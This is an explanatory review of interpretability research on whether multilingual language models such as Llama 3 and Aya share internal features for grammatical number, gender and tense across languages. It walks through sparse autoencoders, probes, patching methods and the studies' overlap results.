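# Shared sparse-autoencoder features for grammatical number, gender and tense across languages

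## Grammatical categories, sparse autoencoders and causal tests

A multilingual language model could store a grammatical value like "plural" once for all its languages or separately for each one. So far, much of this storage looks shared. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) that many of the internal directions most useful for recognising a value recur across languages, while others matter in only one language. Determining how far the model relies on the shared directions when it selects a word form is a separate and harder problem.

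A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A multilingual model might be expected to share one representation of a grammatical category, such as plural, across languages, because one representation takes up fewer parameters than twenty and lets the model apply what it learns about plurals in English to Turkish. This transfer matters for a model such as Meta's Llama 3, whose training text was over 90% English. However, Brinkmann and colleagues point out that grammatical categories do not correspond one to one across languages, and a representation shaped by English may fit another language badly.

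### Number, gender, tense and agreement

A grammatical category is a variable such as number, gender or tense, and a value is one setting of it, such as plural, feminine or past. Linguists often call a category a "feature", which can be confusing because interpretability researchers use the same word for a direction inside a model. Agreement is the requirement that a word's form match another word's number, gender or person, as in "the dog barks" but "the dogs bark".

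Most of the labels in this research come from Universal Dependencies, a community project that marks each word of a text with its part of speech and grammatical values. *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (Mikulová, Štěpánková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project now has 319 treebanks (collections of labelled sentences) in 179 languages. Brinkmann and colleagues say their labels follow UniMorph, a scheme that gives grammatical values the same names in every language.

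The word for "apple" is enough to show how differently four languages treat number.

| Language | one apple | apples | three apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | an apple | apples | three apples |
| Spanish | una manzana | manzanas | tres manzanas |
| Turkish | bir elma | elmalar | üç elma |
| Chinese | yí gè píngguǒ | píngguǒ | sān gè píngguǒ |

A grammatical category has overt marking in a language when it shows in the form of a word. Turkish marks the plural with -lar or -ler but drops the ending after a numeral, so *üç elmalar* is ungrammatical, as Universal Dependencies' *Number* notes. Chinese nouns keep one form, and a plural suffix appears only in rare cases such as *wǒmen* "we" beside *wǒ* "I", according to Universal Dependencies' *UD for Chinese*. A noun without overt marking can still refer to more than one thing. In Shigatse Tibetan, for example, *ri* means both "mountain" and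 "mountains", according to Haspelmath's *Occurrence of Nominal Plurality*. Of the 291 languages in Haspelmath's sample, 133 require a plural on all nouns and 28 have no plural nouns. In the rest, the plural is optional or limited to nouns for humans.

Languages also differ in where a value appears. In "the red apples are good", two words show the plural, "apples" and "are". In the Spanish *las manzanas rojas son buenas*, all five words do, because articles, adjectives and verbs inflect for number along with nouns, as Universal Dependencies' *UD for Spanish* sets out. In Turkish, the verb can appear with or without the plural ending when the subject is plural, so "the students will read books" is *öğrenciler kitap okuyacak* or *okuyacaklar*. The form without the ending is preferred when the sentence names its subject. A singular verb in Turkish is therefore poor evidence of a singular subject.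 Chinese verbs do not change for number, so researchers have few number-marked words to study. In one Chinese treebank, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* counts 267 tokens labelled for number, 214 of them pronouns.

Gender is the category that most often misleads. Treebanks label it on individual words, but linguists define it by agreement between words. In Corbett's *Number of Genders*, a language has gender only if other words change form depending on the type of noun. Russian has gender by this definition, since the verb "lay" is *ležal* after the word for magazine, *ležala* after the word for book and *ležalo* after the word for letter in otherwise identical sentences. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has separate words for "boy" and "girl" but no gender, because no other word in the sentence changes to match. Somewhat more than half of the 256 languages Corbett surveyed have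 no gender.

Spanish assigns every noun one of two genders, and articles and many adjectives agree with the noun: *el libro rojo* "the red book", *la manzana roja* "the red apple". Some adjectives, such as *grande* "big", have one form for both genders. English marks gender only on third-person pronouns (he, she, it), according to Universal Dependencies' *Gender*. Turkish doesn't mark it even on pronouns, so *geldi* can mean "he came", "she came" or "it came". Spoken Chinese doesn't mark gender either, but a language model processes written Chinese, which distinguishes 他 "he" from 她 "she" even though they sound the same.

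A noun's grammatical gender can differ from the gender of the person it refers to. Spanish *la persona* ("the person") is feminine even when the person is a man. Czech *hrad* is masculine and German *Burg* is feminine, though both mean "castle", and Universal Dependencies' *Universal features* notes that many nouns are masculine "without any relation to sex". However, Kibort and Corbett write in *Gender* that every known gender system has some basis in meaning, and that nouns for women are usually feminine, but many languages assign the remaining nouns by their sound or endings. English doesn't assign gender to nouns like *book* and *castle*. If one direction inside a model responds to masculine words in both English and Spanish, those words therefore most likely share a reference to male people, and the direction may have little to do with nouns like *libro* ("book").

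Gender and number also tend to be marked on the same word. The Spanish article *las*, for example, is both feminine (compare *los*) and plural (compare *la*). A direction that activates on *las* could represent feminine, plural, or the combination of the two.

Tense varies in the same ways. English verbs have a present and a past form, such as "is" and "was", and speakers must use the past form even when "yesterday" already gives the time. Universal Dependencies counts four tense values in Spanish: *mata* "kills", *mató* "killed", *mataba* "was killing" and *matará* "will kill". It classes the conditional as a mood, though Spanish grammars often call it a tense, so the number of values depends partly on the labelling scheme. Turkish divides the past by source of information, with *geldi* for an arrival the speaker saw and *gelmiş* for one the speaker heard about or inferred. In Mandarin,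 *tā zuótiān hěn máng* "he was busy yesterday" and *tā jīntiān hěn máng* "he is busy today" differ only in the word for the day. Mandarin has markers of aspect, such as *le* for a completed event, but no tense endings. *Temporal Information in Sentences of Mandarin* examines how speakers still arrive at consistent readings of when things happened. In Dahl and Velupillai's survey in *The Past Tense*, 88 of 222 languages have no grammatical marking of the past, while Yagua, an Amazonian language, has five past tenses for increasing distance in time.

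Mandarin has no past tense, but a model could still represent past time for Mandarin text. A direction that responds to "past" in both English and Mandarin would have to track meaning rather than word forms.

### The residual stream and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the network behind current language models, turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) describe it in *CausalGym* as a bottleneck, because information from the input can affect the output only if the stream holds it at some token in every layer.

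One of their examples is the opening "The author near the senators", which has to continue with "is". The subject's number enters the stream at "author", but the model predicts the verb three words later, at "senators", where the nearest noun is plural and suggests the wrong verb form. Attention (the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another) has to carry the information that the subject is singular from "author" to "senators". The vector at "senators" must then contain a trace of this information, but it is hard to locate.

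Most single neurons, meaning individual numbers in the vector, are hard to interpret. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more things than it has neurons, so it gives each thing a direction that spans many neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three things with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes when any of the three things is present, so its value alone can't identify any of them. The directions interfere with one another a little, but this does little harm as long as the things they represent seldom occur together.

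A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network whose purpose is to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε

Here b is a constant offset, each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is its activation, the amount of that direction present in x. The last term, ε, is the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce. A feature is one direction vᵢ together with its activation. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, but nearly all the activations are zero for any one token. The SAE is trained to keep both ε and the number of active features small. Brinkmann and colleagues use a variant, the gated SAE, that determines which features are active separately from how strongly they are active.

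Take an invented vector of three numbers, x = (1.4, 1.9, 0.5), and an SAE with b = (0.1, 0, 0.2). Suppose two features are active. The first, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), has activation 2 and tends to fire on plural nouns. The second, v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), has activation 0.5 and fires on past-tense verbs. Then:

- 2 × v₁ = (1.2, 1.6, 0)
- 0.5 × v₂ = (0, 0.3, 0.4)
- b plus both = (1.3, 1.9, 0.6)
- ε = x minus that sum = (0.1, 0, −0.1)

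The middle number of x, 1.9, is part plural and part past. Anyone who watched that neuron alone would see it rise for both.

The question is then whether the same vᵢ is active on plurals in French, Hebrew and Turkish, or a different one in each. SAE training uses no grammatical labels, so a researcher names v₁ "plural" after looking at the words that activate it, and the name can be too broad or wrong. An SAE also recovers only what the model encodes along linear directions, and training a second SAE on the same model can produce a different dictionary.

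### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on treebank labels to read a grammatical value from a model's activations. To distinguish singular from plural, a linear probe computes the score w · x + c, with the weights w and the constant c learned in training. A positive score means plural. With w = (0.5, 1, 0) and c = −1, the vector above scores 0.7 + 1.9 − 1 = 1.6, which converts to an 83% probability of plural.

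A probe that does well on sentences outside its training set shows only that the information is present in the activations. Spanish plurals end in -s, for example, and the residual stream could carry a trace of that spelling. A probe that relied on the trace would be equally accurate whether or not later layers used it. Brinkmann and colleagues make a related distinction between a model encoding a concept and being able to use it when generating text.

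### Ablation, patching and their approximation

To test whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the output. The bluntest way is ablation, which removes the feature, usually by setting its activation to zero. In the example, setting f₁ to zero and leaving ε unchanged turns x into (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The probe's score falls from 1.6 to −0.6, and its classification changes to singular.

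That flip is a change in the probe's output. When the SAE and the probe both work on the same layer, the drop equals the activation times the dot product of the two directions, 2 × (w · v₁) = 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, and the model's later layers are not involved. The result therefore shows only which features the probe depends on. Testing the model's own agreement requires running the remaining layers with the altered vector and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are".

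Activation patching is a gentler change than ablation, because the new value comes from a real sentence. It needs a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the value under study:

- clean input: "The authors near the senators" (continues with "are")
- patch input: "The author near the senators" (continues with "is")

The researcher runs the model on both inputs, then runs the clean input again with one component, such as one feature at one token, set to the value it took on the patch input. The input text is unchanged and still contains the plural noun "senators". The output measure m can be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The change in m caused by the swap is the component's indirect effect. If the swap moves the model from "are" to "is", the component carries number information that the prediction depends on.

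The method is exact but slow, since every component needs its own run, and an SAE has tens of thousands of features. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

indirect effect ≈ (gradient of m at the clean value) × (patch value − clean value)

The gradient is how fast m changes when the activation changes slightly. Two forward runs and one backward run provide the values needed for every component. m can be any measure, including a probe's score. For an ablation, the patch value is zero.

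Suppose a plural feature has activation 2 on the clean input and 0 on the patch input, and that, with the rest of the sentence fixed, m depends on the activation f as m = 3f − 0.5f². On the clean input m is 4, which makes "are" about 55 times as probable as "is". The slope there is 3 − f = 1, so the estimated effect is 1 × (0 − 2) = −2. The true effect is −4, because at f = 0 m is 0 and the two verbs are equally likely. The estimate misses half the effect because the curve is flatter at f = 2 than at lower activations. At f = 2, "are" is already so much more probable than "is" that slightly reducing the activation makes little difference.

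Brinkmann and colleagues reduce this error with integrated gradients, a method that takes more computation because it averages the slope at several points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1.5 at f = 1.5 and 2.5 at f = 0.5, so the average is 2, and 2 × (−2) gives the correct answer, −4. Two points are enough here only because the invented curve is so simple. A linear probe on the same layer does not have this error because its score is a straight line in f.

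In steering, the reverse of ablation, researchers set or scale an activation while the model generates text, often well above its natural range, and check whether a singular sentence comes out plural. Other researchers use labelled minimal pairs instead of an autoencoder to search for the direction whose replacement changes the verb's form.

The results of any of these interventions can be misread. If two features both carry "plural", removing either one may change nothing, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither matters. A large enough change to the residual stream can also wreck the model's output. If the model starts repeating one token, for example, it no longer writes "are", which a researcher could mistake for a specific effect on number. Researchers therefore need to check that the model still handles tense and gender correctly after a change to number,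 and that removing the same quantity of unrelated features does less damage.

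## Evidence from probes and single neurons

Before SAEs, researchers looked for shared grammar in subspaces of the activation vector and then in single neurons. Most of them studied masked language models, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. The two main ones were multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on 104 languages, and XLM-R, which Facebook trained on 100 languages and more text. Llama 3 and most other current models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token only from the ones before it.

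### A shared subspace for sentence structure

*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) tested whether mBERT represents sentence structure the same way across 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian. Linguists often draw this structure as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased cats", "the" depends on "dog", and both "dog" and "cats" depend on "chased", so "the" is two links from "chased" and three from "cats".

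Chi and colleagues' probe is a matrix B that maps each word's activation vector h to a vector with fewer dimensions. Training adjusts B until the squared distance between two mapped vectors, ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖², is close to the number of links between the two words in the sentence's syntax tree. They call the dimensions that B keeps a syntactic subspace. This subspace is small, since accuracy stopped improving at around 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions. To score the probe, they rebuilt each tree from the predicted distances and counted the correct links.

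Probes trained and tested on the same language found 77% of the links on average, 22 points more than the better of two baselines (mBERT with randomised layers, and a rule that links each word to the next). Probes trained on the other ten languages achieved 70% of that gain on the unseen language, and a single probe for all 11 languages achieved 88% of it. Chinese benefited least from the other languages, with a gain of 7 points compared with 22 for a probe trained on Chinese.

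Chi and colleagues then subtracted each dependent word's mapped vector from that of the word it depends on. These differences formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as subject and object, and the same relation in different languages fell in the same cluster. The probe's training data did not include the names of the relations, so the probe could not have memorised them.

However, knowing a grammatical relation, such as that "dog" is the subject of "chased", identifies the noun that a verb has to agree with, but not whether that noun is singular or plural. Chi and colleagues also write that their method cannot support claims about what causes the model's decisions, and that word pieces common to two languages might explain some of the transfer. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) later provided causal evidence in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized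 Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They isolated mechanisms for three constructions, including subject-verb number agreement, and found that these mechanisms transferred across languages in four models.

### Neurons for number, gender and tense

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked individual neurons without using a probe. For number, they averaged the activations of all plural words and of all singular words, then ranked the neurons by the difference between the two averages. In mBERT, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons for number, whereas two random selections would share about 13. But the results depended heavily on the ranking method, and a ranking based on one type of probe rarely gave consistent neurons across languages.

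Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) ran the largest study of this kind, *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, which covers 43 languages and 14 categories in mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R. For each combination of language and category, they trained a linear probe on the model's last layer, varying the subset of neurons during training so that the probe could work with any subset. They then built a set of 50 neurons by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the probe's predictions. They kept all forms of a word in the same data split, so a probe that had memorised *manzana* in training would not be tested on *manzanas*.

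On average, two languages shared about 20% of these neurons, or 10 out of 50. Two random sets of 50 neurons drawn from 768 would share about three. Stańczak and colleagues then tested each pair of languages separately, correcting for the large number of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs with a statistically significant overlap.

| Category | Language pairs | mBERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
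|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |

Number is the most widely shared of the three categories. Stańczak and colleagues found that overlap is generally lower for categories with more values, which may help explain the low figures for tense. Overlap was also higher between closely related languages and for languages with more training text. The percentages probably understate the sharing, because the correction is strict and a pair of languages can share more neurons than expected by chance and still miss the threshold.

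The larger XLM-R had fewer significant pairs than the smaller one in 11 of the 14 categories. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that a small model must reuse neurons across languages because it has no room for separate ones. Number doesn't fit this explanation, because its share of significant pairs rose from 51% in the smaller model to 74% in the larger one. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, a 2024 follow-up, tracked overlap during the training of BLOOM, an autoregressive model, at three sizes. Overlap tended to grow, though with sudden drops, especially in the smaller models. Higher overlap also correlated with better transfer between languages.

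These neurons are linked to a category, such as gender, rather than to a value, such as feminine. The gender probe had to distinguish all of a language's genders at once, so a shared neuron could help identify feminine, masculine or both. The sample also lacks some of the most informative cases, since it has no gender labels for English and covers only parts of speech for Chinese.

To test whether the model uses such neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top neurons from each ranking and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The model relied more on the top neurons from their ranking, a simple difference of averages, than on those from either probe-based ranking, although theirs was not the best ranking for classification.

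### Neurons that change the choice of verb

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) measured the models' own choice of verb. They translated English test sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish and compared mBERT with XGLM, an autoregressive multilingual model. They also tested monolingual models.

Take the prompt "The doctor near the cars", which needs "observes". Mueller and colleagues computed the ratio

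y = p("observe") / p("observes")

which should be below 1. They then patched in one neuron's value from "The doctors near the cars" and computed the ratio again. They define the indirect effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1. If y rises from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, the effect is 0.5. A positive effect means that the neuron normally helps the model choose the correct form.

One study compared the 30 neurons with the largest average effects for each language and sentence type. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significantly above chance for every sentence type. In mBERT, most of the overlaps were not significant. Even in XGLM, most of the top neurons were specific to one language, and two languages shared far fewer of them than two sentence types within the same language did. Apart from Finnish, the other languages were similar to English, which made shared neurons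 more likely than they would be among less similar languages.

The shared neurons seem to concern agreement. In English, the top agreement neurons had almost no overlap with those for common word pairs such as "coaxial cable" or for plausible descriptions such as "red apple". However, replacing the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones changed some of the top neurons, so part of the effect may depend on particular words. The method also required single-token subjects and verbs, which restricted the test to very frequent words.

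Mueller and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right might lead autoregressive models to handle agreement differently from masked ones. But they tested only one multilingual model of each type, and XGLM has about five times as many parameters as mBERT, so the difference could instead come from size or training data.

Their mBERT result may differ from that of Stańczak and colleagues, who found significant overlap for number in 40% of language pairs in the same model, because the two studies measured different things. Stańczak and colleagues selected neurons in the last layer that help a probe recognise number, while the other study selected neurons in any layer that change the verb form the model predicts. Languages could easily share the first kind of neuron without sharing the second.

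Thirty neurons are also a tiny part of the mechanism. When Mueller and colleagues changed more and more neurons together in simple English sentences, the effect in XGLM kept growing until they had changed 16.5% of the neurons, or more than 4,000. In Dutch, the figure was 37.5%. In mBERT, the effect reached about 340 at its peak but fell to nearly zero once they had changed every neuron, because many neurons weakly favour the wrong verb. A few neurons can therefore have a strong effect even when the model as a whole has only a weak preference.

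Later causal studies of agreement looked at other components. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found a direction for subject number that English and Spanish share. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared attention heads across 29 languages and found the most sharing among languages with overt marking on the verb.

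### Agreement neurons in five languages

De Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, also used probes, but to study agreement in English, French, German, Russian and Hebrew. They trained a classifier to tell from the activations at the verb whether a sentence was grammatical, as in "the author smiles" versus "the author smile". In a second set of sentences, a long phrase separated the subject from the verb. They ranked the neurons of the most accurate layer by their weight in the classifier and kept the top 100 of 768 for each language.

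In mBERT, pairs of languages shared an average of 25 of these neurons for the short sentences and 28 for the long ones, compared with 13 expected by chance. They shared more in XLM-R, over three times the chance level for the long sentences. Depending on sentence length, three or four neurons in mBERT and six or ten in XLM-R were in the top 100 for all five languages, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. A second ranking, based on Antverg and Belinkov's difference of averages, gave similar results.

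The evidence was weakest for Hebrew. De Varda and Marelli tested 104 combinations of two to five languages, and the four that were not significant all included Hebrew. They point out that Hebrew is the only one of the five languages outside the Indo-European family, and that it often inflects a word by changing the vowels between its consonants. As a result, two forms of a verb may share no tokens. The classifiers were also less accurate for Hebrew, which could have made its ranking noisier.

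They then tested single neurons on a new type of sentence. One XLM-R neuron, number 5066, by itself classified 64% of sentences correctly across the five languages and 84% in French, where guessing gives 50%. It also reached 64% in Italian, which they had not used to choose it. But when they set this neuron to zero and gave the classifier the rest of the layer, accuracy hardly changed, going from 90.5% to 90.4% in English and from 83.0% to 83.3% in Hebrew. Other neurons evidently carry the same information, and even randomly chosen ones from the same layers usually did better than guessing.

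XLM-R itself may still depend on neuron 5066, since this test involved only the classifier. The classifier had to detect a mismatch between subject and verb, whichever of the two was plural, so 5066 isn't a "plural" neuron.

Later work removed many neurons at once and did measure the model's own preferences. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied seven newer autoregressive models. For each of 67 English constructions, the researchers found the 1% of neurons whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and set those activations to zero. The models' accuracy in preferring the grammatical sentence fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for a random 1% of neurons. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Google's Gemma. In a separate comparison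 of 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more neurons for subject-verb agreement.

### From neurons to features

By 2023 there was good evidence that models share neurons for number and for agreement across languages, but it was hard to infer from this how they represent a single grammatical value, such as the plural. One difficulty is that two languages can use the same neurons in different ways. Suppose the plural adds (1, 1) to the activations of two neurons in French and (1, −1) in Hebrew. Both languages use the same two neurons, but the directions are perpendicular, so adding the French plural direction to the activations for a Hebrew sentence would not make the sentence's representation any more plural.

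The other difficulty is that one neuron can mix several features, which SAEs are meant to separate. In the invented vector (1.4, 1.9, 0.5) from the discussion of SAEs, setting the second neuron to zero removes what both the plural and the past tense add to it, but leaves the 1.2 that the plural adds to the first neuron. This damages tense without fully removing number. Real neurons can have even more roles. In Gemma, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found one that was in the top 1% for 52 of their 67 constructions. If intervening on such a neuron changes a verb, the cause may be something other than number.

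Work since then has somewhat weakened the case against neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard agreement test, and that a computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with SAE features. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an English agreement circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, a small open model. However, these neurons are inside a layer's feed-forward network, whereas the multilingual studies compared individual numbers in the residual stream.

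Mixed neurons remained a problem in the residual stream. Brinkmann and colleagues say they compare languages by SAE features instead because changing a neuron often affects concepts unrelated to the one under study.

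## Feature overlap and ablation across 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues compared SAE features instead of neurons. They trained probes for grammatical values in each language, found the features that most affected each probe, and counted how many of those features recurred across languages. They then removed the recurring features and measured how much worse the probes performed. The results suggest extensive sharing, but they cover only what a probe can read from the model's activations, not the model's choice of words.

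### Models, languages and probes

Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B each have about eight billion parameters. Llama-3-8B was trained mainly on English text, whereas Cohere developed Aya-23-8B to support 23 languages. The researchers used those 23 languages for both models. Fifteen are Indo-European: five Romance languages (French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian and Spanish), four Slavic (Czech, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian), three Germanic (Dutch, English and German), plus Greek, Hindi and Persian. The other eight are Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese.

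The team took labeled sentences from version 2.1 of Universal Dependencies and left out anything labeled in fewer than six languages. The overlap results cover 14 values: four cases, two genders (feminine and masculine), two numbers (singular and plural), three persons, two tenses (present and past) and negation.

Each linear probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream after layer 16, the middle of the model, where the team expected to find the most abstract information. Its input was the sum of the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence.

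Because of the sum, a probe classifies the whole sentence. In "The teacher helps the students", for example, a probe for the plural should give a positive score because of "students", although the subject and verb are singular. The sum also tends to grow with sentence length, and longer sentences are more likely to contain any given value. Unless the training sentences were similar in length, a probe could therefore get some of its accuracy from length alone.

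### What the gate adds

The team trained one SAE for each model on vectors from the same layer, using 250 million tokens of The Pile, a collection of mostly English text. They set the expansion factor to 8, so each SAE has eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. For Llama-3-8B, this gives 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 features. This is consistent with *llama-3-8b-it-res* (Han, 2024), where the SAE for the chat version of the same model has 65,536 features at a factor of 16, or 16 × 4,096.

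A plain SAE computes its activations in one step:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W and c are learned weights and constants, b is the offset that the SAE adds back when it rebuilds x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the activations. The penalty is meant to push most activations to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should stay nonzero.

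Suppose a vector contains exactly 2 units of the plural direction and λ is 0.4. With the squared error, the quantity to minimise is

(2 − f)² + 0.4f

The correct activation, f = 2, gives a loss of 0.8, but f = 1.8 gives 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, so training settles on 1.8. The missing 0.2 ends up in the error term ε.

A gated SAE avoids this by computing two numbers for each feature:

- gate: g = W_gate(x − b) + c_gate
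- magnitude: m = ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + c_mag)

The activation is m if g is above zero, and zero otherwise. The penalty applies only to the gate. In the example, the penalty can lower g to 1.8 without harm because g only has to stay positive, and m can still take the correct value of 2.

Training the gate requires an extra loss term. An on/off switch has no slope, so the reconstruction error can't be used to adjust g. The extra term measures how well the gate values would reconstruct x if they were used as activations. It uses a frozen copy of the dictionary so that the shrunken gate values don't distort the real one.

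More accurate activations help here because features are ranked by activation size. The gate does not affect whether French and Hebrew plurals share one feature or have separate ones.

### Ranking features by their effect on a probe

To rank the features, the team estimated each one's indirect effect on the probe's score, using integrated gradients with ten steps. The estimate is exact here, because the probe is linear and on the same layer. If the patch value is zero, it reduces to a simple product:

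effect of feature i = (w · vᵢ) × (sum of fᵢ over the tokens in the sentence)

In the invented example from the first section, the plural feature had w · v₁ = 1.1, so three plural nouns, each with an activation of 2, would add 1.1 × 6 = 6.6 to the probe's score for "plural". The past-tense feature has nothing to do with number, but its direction isn't perpendicular to the probe's weights (w · v₂ = 0.6), so two past-tense verbs, each with an activation of 0.5, would add 0.6 to the same score.

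Brinkmann and colleagues found that a small fraction of the features accounted for most of the effect on each probe, while many others had small effects. They kept the top 32 features for each value in each language. Some of the lower-ranked features among the 32 may be like the past-tense one in the example. The paper doesn't report how the results change with a shorter or longer list.

### How many features recur

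For the same value in different languages, these lists overlapped by up to 50%. The overlap was higher for values that occur in more languages, such as those of number. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that the team counted as marking gender. The team didn't report which gender it goes with or which words activate it, so it could represent something broader, such as the presence of a pronoun.

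For two other features, both from Llama 3, the team did publish examples. Feature 31536 is active on plural nouns, and its example sentences include:

- English: "The teacher helped the students"
- German: *Die Frauen haben* ("the women have")
- Finnish: *Taiteilijat ovat kokoontuneet* ("the artists have gathered")
- Indonesian: *Lelaki-lelaki itu* ("those men")

The four languages form these plurals with different endings or, in Indonesian, by repeating the noun, so shared spelling can't explain why one feature covers them all. Finnish isn't one of the 23 languages, so the feature extends beyond the data used to select it.

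The examples for the past-tense feature, 10710, are less varied. All four sentences, in English, German, Dutch and Finnish, use a past form of "to be" and follow the pattern "When Mary was in the bed, she". They show that the feature responds to more than one language, but they don't show whether it covers the past tense of other verbs. The team chose such examples by inspecting a subset of the features, and it describes many of those features as interpretable without giving a count.

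Most features recur in only a few languages, and the number of features falls steeply, roughly following a power law, as the number of languages that share them rises. For most grammatical values, though, several features matter in nearly every language that has the value. The team shows this pattern for the masculine, the past tense and the accusative case in both models.

### What an overlap of 50% means

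The team measured overlap as intersection over union, meaning the number of features that two lists have in common divided by the number of distinct features in both lists together. Two lists of 32 that share s features contain 64 − s distinct features, so

overlap = s / (64 − s)

An overlap of 50% requires about 21 shared features, since 21/43 is 49%. Thirteen shared features give 25%, and six give 10%. Intersection over union, the measure used here, gives lower percentages than the one used by Stańczak and colleagues, who divided the number of shared neurons by the length of one list. Their average of 10 shared neurons out of 50 is 20% by their measure and 11% (10/90) by intersection over union.

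Drawing features uniformly at random gives far too low a baseline for the overlap, because features don't have equal chances of being on a list. Under that baseline, two lists of 32 drawn from 32,768 features would share 32 × 32 / 32,768 features on average, or about 0.03. But many features are inactive in ordinary sentences and can't affect any probe. Others are active in almost every sentence, whatever its grammar, so summing over tokens gives them a large total. If only 100 features were active enough to make the lists, two random lists of 32 would share about 10 features on average, for an overlap of 19%.

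A better baseline would draw random features that are active as often as the real ones, or repeat the ranking with probes trained on shuffled labels. The paper includes no such baseline. It also doesn't estimate the highest overlap that could be expected, which would help interpret the results. Two probes for the Spanish plural, trained on different halves of the Spanish data, would probably not produce the same 32 features. If they shared only 25, an overlap of 50% between Spanish and Turkish would be close to the maximum.

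It also doesn't state how it combines more than two languages into one percentage, and the choice can make a large difference. Take three languages with four top features each:

- French: A, B, C, D
- Hebrew: A, B, E, F
- Turkish: A, C, E, G

Each pair of languages shares two of six distinct features, so the average over pairs is 33%. Only one of the seven distinct features across all three lists (A), or 14%, is on every list. Four of the seven (A, B, C and E), or 57%, are on at least two lists. It is unclear from the chart's caption, "Proportion of features shared across languages (intersection over union)", which of these the team calculated.

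The 50% figure seems most likely to be an average over pairs of languages. If it meant that half of all distinct features were on every language's list, it would be hard to reconcile with the finding that most features recur in only a few languages. If it meant that half were on at least two lists, it would be much weaker evidence of sharing. The other measures also depend on how many languages have the grammatical value, so the figures for number and gender would be hard to compare.

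### Overlap between different values

The overlap between grammatical values, such as the plural and the past tense, is the closest thing in the paper to a realistic baseline. If the feature lists for those two values were as similar as the lists for the plural in two languages, the shared features would have little to do with grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues took the multilingual features for each value, those listed for at least two languages, and measured what fraction each pair of values shared. The average was 13.9%, with a spread of 10.7 points.

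That overlap is well below the highest overlap for a single value across languages, which suggests that many of the features are specific to their values. It is also far more than random draws would produce, so some features serve several probes. The two measures use different sets, so the difference between them doesn't measure the amount of truly grammatical sharing.

Singular and masculine share 40.6% of their multilingual features. The team attributes this overlap to words that mark both values at once, such as French *il* and Hebrew *hu* (both "he") and many adjectives in the two languages. A feature for "masculine singular" would be useful to both probes and so appear on both lists.

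Such a feature would still be shared across languages, but it would not represent either value by itself. Removing it would weaken the representation of both number and gender. A less interesting explanation is that singular and masculine words are very common, so features active on common nouns and pronouns might help both probes even if they don't distinguish "he" from "she" or "they".

### An English-heavy model and a balanced one

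Feature overlap was largely the same in Llama 3 and Aya, with a few exceptions such as negation. Llama 3 apparently did just as well without the balanced training text that many researchers have assumed a model needs to represent languages in a shared way.

Feature overlap was similar in Llama 3 and the model trained on balanced text, although Brinkmann and colleagues had suggested a reason to expect more sharing in Llama 3. A model that learns one language thoroughly might develop robust grammatical representations and extend them to others, while a model trained on balanced text might start with separate representations for each language and never merge them. They conclude that the size of the training text may matter more than its balance, since even a small share of a very large collection can contain a lot of Turkish or Hebrew.

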